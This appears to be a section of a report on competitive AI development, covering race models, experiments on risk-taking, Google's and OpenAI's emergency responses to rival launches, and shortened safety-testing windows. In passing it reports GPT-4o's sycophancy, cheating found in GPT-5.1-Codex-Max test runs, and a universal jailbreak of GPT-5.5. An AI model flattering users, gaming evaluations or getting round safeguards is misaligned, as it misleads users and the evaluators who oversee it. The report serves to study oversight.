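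Between the two levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and a hazard equivalent to a constant 0.9. If the firms start level on the threshold, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each per unit of its initial profit rate, and racing together is worth about 0.345. A slightly more advanced firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but each will do so only if it expects the other to pace too and expects that breaking the arrangement would start a race.

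Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that paces gives up less growth. Patience and a higher hazard also help. However, pacing only works if the firms have not already gone too far above the threshold. If they have, waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice so much growth, and leave them exposed to danger for so long, that the leader would rather keep racing. This suggests that restraint becomes harder to arrange the longer a race has gone on.

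Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm can develop a model in secret for a time L before deploying it. If it starts racing while its rival keeps pacing, it builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. With g = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed development. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up because both firms are now going at full speed. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing therefore survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a lab's internal research could shorten the delay. They assume that a hidden model is harmless until it is deployed, so their analysis leaves out any danger from a lab's internal use.

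*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes two different assumptions that make stopping more likely. A firm that stops can never start again, and danger comes only from developing more advanced technology, so a firm can safely keep earning money from what it has already built. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop in every equilibrium where the danger eventually outweighs the gain from getting ahead. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Competing firms still develop the technology at least as far as a firm without an active rival would, and often further.

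If labs take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In one example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time, even though disaster would arrive after one unit on average. Only very poor monitoring could therefore cause an endless race by itself.

Distrust is a more serious obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news can even make this worse, because a firm then loses little by racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops. In the same example, with about an 8 percent chance that a rival is willing to stop, the firms can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. With delays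 between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster. It becomes worthwhile for one firm to stop first and rely on the other to follow only when the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units.

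## Experiments on who takes the risk: leaders, equals or followers

Researchers use race models to deduce how labs would behave under assumed incentives. Experiments can test whether people respond to such incentives and whether their position in the race affects their choices. A firm in a race decides how much to invest in getting ahead and whether to take a dangerous shortcut. Economists have studied the investment decision for much longer than the decision to take a shortcut.

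### Why level firms should invest most

Early studies, inspired by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, typically found less innovation where competition was stronger, because competition reduces the profits from successful innovation. Later studies found the opposite. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model in which both effects occur, depending on how close the firms are in technology.

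Suppose two firms make the same product, customers spend $100 million a year on it, and each innovation halves a firm's costs. A firm that is one innovation ahead can set its price at its rival's cost, take the whole market and make $50 million in profit, while the follower earns nothing. When the firms are level, their profits range from $25 million each if they collude fully to nothing in an all-out price war.

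Stronger competition therefore lowers the profits of level firms. If those profits fall from $25 million to $5 million, a level firm that gets ahead gains $45 million instead of $25 million, so it has more reason to invest. But a follower that catches up gains only $5 million instead of $25 million, so it has less reason to invest. Aghion and colleagues call the stronger incentive for level firms the escape-competition effect and the weaker incentive for followers the Schumpeterian effect.

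The table applies their formulas to this market. It ignores discounting and assumes that a follower copies the leader for free 0.3 times a year on average.

| Profit of each firm when level ($ million) | Innovations a year by each level firm | Innovations a year by a follower | Share of time the firms are level (%) | Advances a year in the whole market, including copies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
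| 25 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42 | 0.785 |
| 14 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33 | 0.804 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27 | 0.790 |

As competition becomes stronger, level firms innovate faster, so one of them soon gets ahead. The discouraged follower then takes longer to catch up, so the firms are unequal more of the time. Total progress first rises and then falls, forming an *inverted U*. The curve is very shallow in this example, and with other values progress can rise throughout or fall throughout.

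The leader in this model never invests, because if it innovated again, the follower would automatically learn its previous technology and stay one step behind. The model therefore does not cover a lab that tries to extend its lead, or one that is several steps behind.

### Evidence from industries and the laboratory

Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on 311 firms in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and treated lower profit margins as a sign of more competition. Patenting peaked in industries with margins of about 5 percent after financing costs. The result was similar when they used privatisations, the European single market and competition investigations to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. As the theory predicts, patenting rose and fell more steeply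 with competition where firms were technologically closer.

Later work gives less reason for confidence in the inverted U. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the British data with different statistical methods and still found the curve, but only if it was assumed to have the same shape in every industry. FORRT's *Competition and Innovation*, a replication database entry, lists a 2011 reanalysis by Correa in which the relationship did not hold. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. A replication with Japanese data from 1964 to 2006, also titled *Competition and Innovation*, found an inverted U overall, but that result was fragile when the curve could differ by decade and industry.

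Laboratory experiments can test the two incentives without relying on patents or profit margins. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants could pay for research that might move their technology up one step. They strengthened competition by reducing what participants earned when level with their rival. Level participants then invested significantly more, and those who had fallen behind invested less. These results support both incentives in the theory, even if the inverted U does not hold across real industries.

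### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Unlike these studies, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offered firms a dangerous way to go faster. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The participants were 28 years old on average, and 44 percent were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

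Participants played in pairs, with each person acting as a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a participant forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself. Each participant got 2p if both chose Safe and 4p if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe got 4.8p and the other got 1.2p. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and participants who tied got £1 each.

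Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40 percent risk. After every round, participants saw both players' moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

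A pair that always chose Safe would earn an average of £1.18 each. A pair that always chose Unsafe would earn £1.22 each at the lowest risk level, but only 54p at the middle one and 14p at the highest. Caution was therefore valuable at the two higher risk levels, provided both participants were cautious. Someone who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would earn just 11p.

Before the race, Fernández Domingos and Han measured each participant's attitude to risk by offering six gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The safest paid 56p either way, and the riskiest paid 4p or £1.40. People who chose riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe significantly more often in the race.

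The level of danger also had less effect than expected. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that participants would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results. In that version, 69 percent of participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap.

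### Behind, level or ahead

The effect of position comes from an exploratory analysis, which Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing that their main predictions had failed. It covers 2,888 decisions and estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each step of lead. The analysis does not estimate level participants separately, but the fitted model implies the following odds relative to a level participant with the same previous round.

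| Moves in the previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both Safe | 1.34 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | 1.08 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | 0.84 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | 0.81 | 1 | 1.23 |

If a level participant had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after both had played Safe, someone a full step behind would have a 57 percent chance and someone a full step ahead 43 percent. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out participants' first moves (p = 0.113). After a participant's own Unsafe move, however, the estimates suggest that leaders were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that assumes position has the same effect throughout, each step ahead was associated with 7 to 11 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, which was not significant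 at the 5 percent level.

The title's claim that falling behind *drives* unsafe development is therefore stronger than the evidence. But the simpler analysis may also hide a real effect. People who like the Unsafe move get ahead by using it, so the leaders include many who would choose Unsafe in any position. Accounting for first moves removes some of this bias and shifts the estimates towards more caution among leaders. Giving randomly chosen participants a head start would be a much better test.

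The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. In the full analysis, if a participant was in an average position and had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds that the participant would play Unsafe next by about 80 percent. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the increase was about 33 percent and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

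Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or copy their rival after a fixed first move. The simulation reproduced the broad differences between risk levels, but none of its players responds to being ahead or behind, so it adds no evidence that position matters. It fitted the data best when players paid little attention to which strategies earned more.

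### Investing less and risking more

The experiments on investment found that stronger competition discouraged followers, while the 2026 experiment gives weak evidence that followers take more risks. These results are compatible because investing and taking risks are different decisions. A lab that cannot afford to match the leader's spending on computing power could still release its model without a final month of tests, and this shortcut might even appeal to it more because it costs so little.

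Theories of contests also predict that followers gamble. Suppose a lab is six months behind and has one more chance to catch up. A proven method is certain to gain it three months, so it would still lose. An untested method has a one-in-five chance of gaining nine months and otherwise gains nothing. It gains only 1.8 months on average, but it is the only way to win. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson) shows more generally that patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Using a related model, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) finds that a follower picks a less promising line of research because it differs from the leader's.

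Choosing a risky strategy can also reduce the incentive to invest. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments* (2025) explains that effort affects the result more when there is less randomness, so a low-risk strategy can encourage effort. By the same reasoning, a follower that relies on luck gains less from extra effort.

These theories concern the risk that a project will fail, not the risk that it will cause harm. A lab could bet on an unproven training method and still test the finished model thoroughly. In the 2026 experiment, the Unsafe move always produced more progress and its danger came only at the end, so choosing it was not a bet on whether a project would work.

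### From participants to firms

Every participant in the 2026 experiment had a rival, so the experiment shows how people behaved in a race but not how much competition increased unsafe behaviour.

The setback rule also gave followers an artificial reason to take the risk. A setback could only affect someone who won or tied, so participants who were sure to lose could choose Unsafe without any danger. A real lab in second place can still cause an accident. Participants also bore the whole loss from a setback themselves, which labs would not, so labs might take more risk.

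With a prize of £2, people may have chosen Unsafe out of curiosity or to make the game more exciting. Larger stakes could make them more careful about a setback, but would also make winning more attractive. We can therefore infer very little about firms from the overall rate of unsafe choices. How choices changed with a rival's behaviour is more informative, though this could also differ at higher stakes.

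Laboratory experiments usually recruit students, and the 2026 participants were individuals working alone online. When a firm falls behind, as Google did in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025, executives, engineers and lawyers all take part in its decisions. They might stop a rash decision, or they might favour one because of their bonuses and fear of losing customers. Firms also have years to learn from their decisions, while each participant ran only one short race.

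In a two-player experiment, each player can easily respond to the other's caution. A lab with several rivals can be behind one and ahead of another, and if it returns to safer practice, it may need all of them to follow. The experiment may therefore make mutual caution look easier than it would be among labs. Labs also can't see each other's tests as clearly as participants saw each other's moves, so they may respond to release dates or rumours instead.

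Finally, participants could read their exact risk on the screen, whereas a lab has to test a model to estimate how dangerous it is. If the lab cuts those tests short, it also loses information it needs to decide whether to release the model. An experiment with known probabilities leaves out this effect of rushing, and we can't learn from it whether firms would be more or less careful when they don't know the danger.

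## Google in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025: emergency responses to a rival's product

When executives at a technology company declare a "code red", they tell staff to put other work aside and deal with one threat. Google's management did this in December 2022, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did it in December 2025, after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro. Reporters obtained internal documents in both cases, and these show more about how a lab reacts when a rival gets ahead than release dates do.

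### Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT

Google's researchers had developed the core technology behind ChatGPT, and the company had built its own chatbot, LaMDA, but decided against releasing it widely. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, explained why in a November 2022 interview with the Associated Press, which Fortune (2023) carried. He said Google would not yet let people mass-produce AI-generated material without controls, and that leading the way would be irresponsible. Four weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free.

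Google also had commercial reasons to wait. That December, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that advertising brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue. People who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. False or offensive answers could also damage a brand Google had spent decades building, while OpenAI had much less to lose.

Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording from inside Google, reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse and harmful content) and other departments to develop and release new AI products. The reassignments were to last until a conference in May. Grant and Metz did not name the projects these teams left behind. It is also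 unclear whether the Trust and Safety staff checked the new products or helped to build them, which greatly affects how much scrutiny the products received.

The label "code red" is less certain than the reassignments. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase himself, though Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny that someone had. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* summarised a further New York Times report that the two founders had met executives to discuss AI strategy.

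The most specific claims about deadlines come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by The Decoder, said that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to all its services with more than a billion users. Wired later interviewed more than 50 current and former employees and found, according to Quartz's summary, that Google had given a team 100 days to build a ChatGPT competitor. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of Google's chatbot, said on the record that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

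### Bard and Bing chat

On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Pichai announced a chatbot called Bard. Fortune (2023) reported that it ran on LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine. *Search War!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described both announcements and one from the Chinese search company Baidu.

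Both American launches soon went wrong in public. In an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the error became news. Microsoft's demonstration misstated figures from a clothing company's financial report. In long conversations, Bing chat insulted some early users and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

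Haste only partly explains these failures. Chatbots of that period, including ChatGPT, often made things up. But anyone who checked the Bard advertisement could have found the telescope error in a few minutes, so Google's launch was probably hurried. The Bing failure is more relevant to safety, because the worst behaviour appeared in long conversations, which take testers longer to explore than single questions.

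Google and Microsoft first responded to ChatGPT without training new large models. Google announced a chatbot based on LaMDA within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before it launched ChatGPT. Google took about a year, until December 2023, to match ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks with its new Gemini model, according to Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*.

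Google's case is good evidence that a rival can change a company's decision about whether to release a product. Google had the chips, the method and a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and a senior researcher had just explained why the company was holding back. Three months later it announced a public chatbot. ChatGPT threatened Google, but it also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot despite its mistakes, which Google could not have known for certain before. Pichai may have acted out of fear, because of this new information, or both.

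### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI was under pressure well before Gemini 3 Pro. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had become popular in August 2025, and in October OpenAI's executives declared a "code orange", a lesser emergency, to speed up ChatGPT's growth. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces the Wall Street Journal report of this. Kahn and colleagues add that OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

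Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. It took first place on LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. OpenAI still had more users, with over 800 million a week on ChatGPT compared with 650 million a month on Google's Gemini app. The real gap was larger than the difference between these figures, because a monthly count includes people who use an app only occasionally. But the Gemini app had gained 200 million monthly users since July.

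Altman sent his memo on 1 December, 13 days after Google's launch. The Journal saw it, and Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents* summarised the main instructions. Staff were to improve ChatGPT's personalisation, speed and reliability, and widen the range of questions it could answer. OpenAI would delay its work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. Gizmodo reported that the plan also included temporarily moving staff between teams. According to the Journal's later report, Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for eight weeks.

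Altman also asked for "better use of user signals" to improve the model and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. User signals include people's choices between two answers that ChatGPT shows them. OpenAI collected millions of these comparisons a day and had used them heavily to train GPT-4o, an earlier model. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that this training hardly improved its results in science or reasoning, but that users liked the model much more.

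The same training had helped make GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Some users became delusional during long conversations with it, and families sued OpenAI, though experts disagree about how far the chatbot caused the illness. The Journal's sources said some staff had warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI says it has since limited the influence of these signals on training and combines them with expert review.

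This resembles the search for nearby improvements in Red Queen competition. OpenAI could see the effect of user signals on daily usage almost at once, but the harm took months to become clear. Under pressure, Altman returned to a method that worked quickly and whose dangers he believed the company had learned to control. He may have been right, but eight weeks gave the company little time to find out.

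### Did the code red bring GPT-5.2 forward?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. According to Fortune (2025), Altman promised in the memo that a new reasoning model would come out "next week" and wrote that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Work on this model must therefore have begun before the code red.

In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was not why it came out that week. OpenAI had been building the model for many months. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), the company's executives also told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, and Simo denied that they had rushed it.

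According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some employees asked for a later release so that the company could improve the model, and executives overruled them. This is compatible with Simo's account, because a lab can work on a model for months and still release it sooner than some of its staff would like. The Journal did not report that the employees wanted more safety tests.

OpenAI also said that some customers had tested the model for "several weeks". Kahn infers that OpenAI had finished it before the code red. That is probably true of the main training, but customers often test early versions, and developers can change a model considerably in its last weeks. The testing period also doesn't rule out a response to Google, since Gemini 3 Pro had been out for more than three weeks when GPT-5.2 arrived. OpenAI could have chosen the December date at any point between Google's launch and the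 memo.

OpenAI's executives had an interest in denying haste, because the company faced lawsuits and accusations that it hurried models to market. Employees who were refused more time may have exaggerated how much it mattered. There is strong evidence that OpenAI reassigned staff and delayed projects because of its rivals, but much weaker evidence that they led it to change GPT-5.2's release date.

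OpenAI postponed at least one product during the emergency while it worked on a safeguard. It had planned to introduce an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in December 2025, but delayed it to the first quarter of 2026 because it was still working out how to identify teenagers without misclassifying adults.

### What a company can speed up in weeks

Product changes are the fastest response to an emergency. Engineers can speed up a chatbot, change its interface or connect it to a search engine within days or weeks, especially if managers assign more people. Post-training can also take only weeks, because the lab starts from an existing model. OpenAI released a new image generator on 16 December and planned to end the code red after a further update in late January.

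Approval is even easier to shorten, because it depends mainly on decisions. If executives decide that a finished model needs three weeks of review instead of six, it comes out three weeks earlier without any technical progress. Google could save an unusually large amount of time this way in 2022, because it had a working chatbot that it had chosen not to release. A lab that already releases models as soon as they are ready has much less time to save, so another emergency would put more pressure on the remaining tests.

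Large training runs are much harder to speed up. More staff may help prepare the data, but they cannot make existing chips run faster. New data centres take longer still, because they need land, electricity and equipment that suppliers may have already promised to other customers.

OpenAI's later difficulties illustrate this limit, because eight weeks of work on ChatGPT could not have solved a problem with pre-training. When OpenAI declared the code red, there were rumours that several of its large pre-training runs in 2025 had failed to produce better models. The company did not confirm them, and its vice president of research for training said that GPT-5.2 included improvements to pre-training. But in August 2026 Altman told TIME that the company had fallen behind on pre-training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026).

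Managers can move existing chips between teams quickly, but each transfer slows another project. An emergency can therefore speed up one product without speeding up the company. According to Calcalist, OpenAI staff told the Journal that last-minute transfers of computing power had caused confusion. During its code red, OpenAI also moved people away from agents and advertising, and favoured the chatbot over longer-term research. In James March's terms, the company moved from exploration towards exploitation.

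### Chips, methods and the calendar

Labs might also release models close together without reacting to one another. Suppose three labs receive the same new chips in the same quarter, use similar training methods and each need about eight months to build a model. Their models will come out within weeks of one another even if none knows what the others are doing.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes conditions that the labs shared. When ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and engineers could adapt them to train AI models. Digital text was abundant, and much office work took place on computers. The article estimates that the world's supply of AI computing power grew 1,000-fold between the beginning of 2022 and the spring of 2026. It also gives a doubling time of seven months, which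 would produce only about a 170-fold increase over that period, so either growth was faster earlier or the two estimates measure different things. Either way, the growth was large enough to speed up every lab that could afford the chips.

Investors can also affect several labs at once. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and needed better models to justify their valuations. Two companies trying to impress the same investors might release models around the same time even if their customers never switched between them.

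Shared inputs are only part of the explanation. How well a lab uses its chips must also matter, and that depends partly on organisational learning. Meta and xAI also had enormous numbers of chips but, in the judgement of Second Thoughts, had not kept up with OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI could not fully use one of its data centres and handed it to Anthropic.

The supply of chips also depends partly on rivalry. In the summer and autumn of 2025, before the code red, Altman signed infrastructure deals worth up to $1.4 trillion. A lab that orders more chips because it fears a rival will train larger models a year or two later, and by then the extra speed will seem to come from better hardware. Li Gan's model leaves out this effect because its labs cannot change the supply of computing power. Rivalry may therefore affect the pace of AI development more over several years than in the weeks after a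 competitor's launch.

### Telling reaction from coincidence

Model releases can easily coincide. In September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI released models on three successive days. NDTV reported that Nikkei had counted 16 models from ten Chinese companies that month, and put the number from the main American labs at ten to 12, including variants and updates. Together, these counts amount to nearly one release a day.

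With so many releases, some will fall close together by chance. If five American companies each released two models on random days in a 30-day month, about one month in four would include three successive days with releases from three different companies. The September run is therefore weak evidence of a reaction. Like the releases of November 2026, it also does not show how quickly the companies built their models.

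Some release dates depend on neither rivals nor chips. The Information reported that in June 2026 Altman told staff OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. Companies also tend to launch in the same weeks because of conferences and holidays.

The best evidence that a lab reacted to a rival's launch would be two release schedules, one written before the launch and one just after it. If the second had an earlier release date and nothing technical had changed, the launch would be the likely reason. Records of when the lab finished the final version of the model, when testers received it and when managers moved chips between teams would show what the lab had accelerated. They would also show whether it saved time through more work or less checking.

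Researchers without access to such records could compare labs. If a new chip speeds up the industry, all the labs that receive it should speed up at about the same time, whether or not a rival has just overtaken them. If rivalry matters, the lab that loses the most customers or falls furthest in the rankings should shorten its release intervals more than the others. To see whether the pattern could be due to chance, researchers could repeat the comparison with randomly chosen dates in place of the rival's launches. They would need many episodes and would have to leave out minor updates, which labs can release almost whenever they like.

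## From six months to days: testing time before release

OpenAI's executives denied in December 2025 that they had rushed GPT-5.2. Eight months earlier, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) had reported a more specific complaint, about the time they allowed for safety tests. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

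Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and found some worrying capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. TechBriefly attributes the hurry to competition, including from DeepSeek's open-weight models, which anyone can download.

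The testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes evaluated a less advanced version than the one it released, or relied on results from an earlier model. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for severe risks and guarding against them.

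The two-month delay is the most worrying detail, because a one-week test of GPT-4 would have missed those capabilities unless testers had worked much faster or looked in the right place first. But the six-month and one-week figures aren't quite comparable, because the six months cover OpenAI's whole pre-release testing programme, while an individual tester may have had the model for only part of that time.

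### What labs and evaluators have disclosed

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives exact testing times for some later models. It draws on evaluators' reports and on system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong.

The table below covers models from 2025 and 2026. METR is a research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, which the developer may still change. The two most recent METR entries come from its own reports and the others from miclchen's collection. A dash means neither source specifies the version.

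| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week for most of the work | – |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release | Early snapshot |
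| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not disclosed | Final checkpoint |

OpenAI's testing windows shrank most before the period the table covers. Outside testers could use versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. That September, METR had six days with o1-preview and could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. The windows disclosed since then have varied without a steady decline. They also differ between testers of the same model. METR had at least 15 days with o3, while some of the Financial Times' sources had less than a week.

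Pressure from a close rival does not easily explain the six days of testing for o1-preview, because no other lab had released a reasoning model at the time. OpenAI may have expected one to do so soon, or may have thought outside tests were less important for this model. The testers' explanation for 2025 is plausible, but the dates alone can't confirm it.

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. As miclchen notes, the code treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most test methods and severe risks. Every disclosed testing window in the table is shorter. GPT-5, released in August 2025 and missing from the table, was at least a partial exception to this pattern. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5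 is no slowdown* that greater access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than for past models.

These disclosures may not be typical, because many labs arrange outside tests without publishing their length. They also leave out most of the work that labs do themselves. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening its safeguards before a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. By the general release, OpenAI was calling this its most extensive evaluation period yet. "Extensive" could refer to the number of tests rather than weeks, but the description is a reason not to assume that total testing time has kept falling.

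### Why a week of access is less than a week of testing

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how evaluators can lose much of their testing time. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November METR learned that the newer checkpoint was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Most of the results in the published report date from after the bug notice, so METR had only about two days to collect the main results for the preliminary report.

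Finding a flaw can also leave the released version untested, because the developer changes the safeguards after the test. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said that its other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may well have worked, but AISI needed time for a second round of tests to find out.

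In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described similar problems across the industry. Some testers said they now had days rather than weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to a model with other testers, and a usage cap stopped them from running large evaluations in the time available. The company EquiStamp had received a request for a harder cybersecurity test, in which models would exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

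Evaluators have little power to demand better conditions, because labs give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with companies. METR also signs non-disclosure agreements. METR (2026) explained in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

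### Which tests need calendar time

Computers can run some tests overnight. For o3, OpenAI used an automatic grader to check whether the model's answers broke the company's content rules. A lab can run thousands of these checks at once and repeat them for each new checkpoint. Better automation could therefore shorten testing without making the tests worse.

People still have to check surprising results. METR used an AI model to look for cheating in 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's test runs. It flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff confirmed cheating in only 14 of them. They also had to work out whether some failed tasks were too hard for the model or broken. Extra chips would not have shortened this work much.

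The time needed for expert probing is harder to predict. AISI needed only six hours to find the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but six hours without a discovery would not have shown that the safeguards were sound. More experts can pursue more ideas at once, but part of the work has to happen in sequence, because experts use the model's response to one attack to choose the next, and some discoveries depend on several earlier ones.

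Trials with human participants usually take longer still. To find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers recruit two similar groups, give only one the model, and let both work for days or weeks. They can prepare the trial in advance, but the participants still need that time to do the work. If the developer releases a much better checkpoint halfway through, the results may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

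New kinds of test often take the most time. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release, and had less time than that for testing. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that longer windows let evaluators design tests for a particular model and repeat them. Repeating tests can also help the developer, because it may show that an alarming first result was wrong. But the developer has to assign staff to supervise the work, and may have to delay the release.

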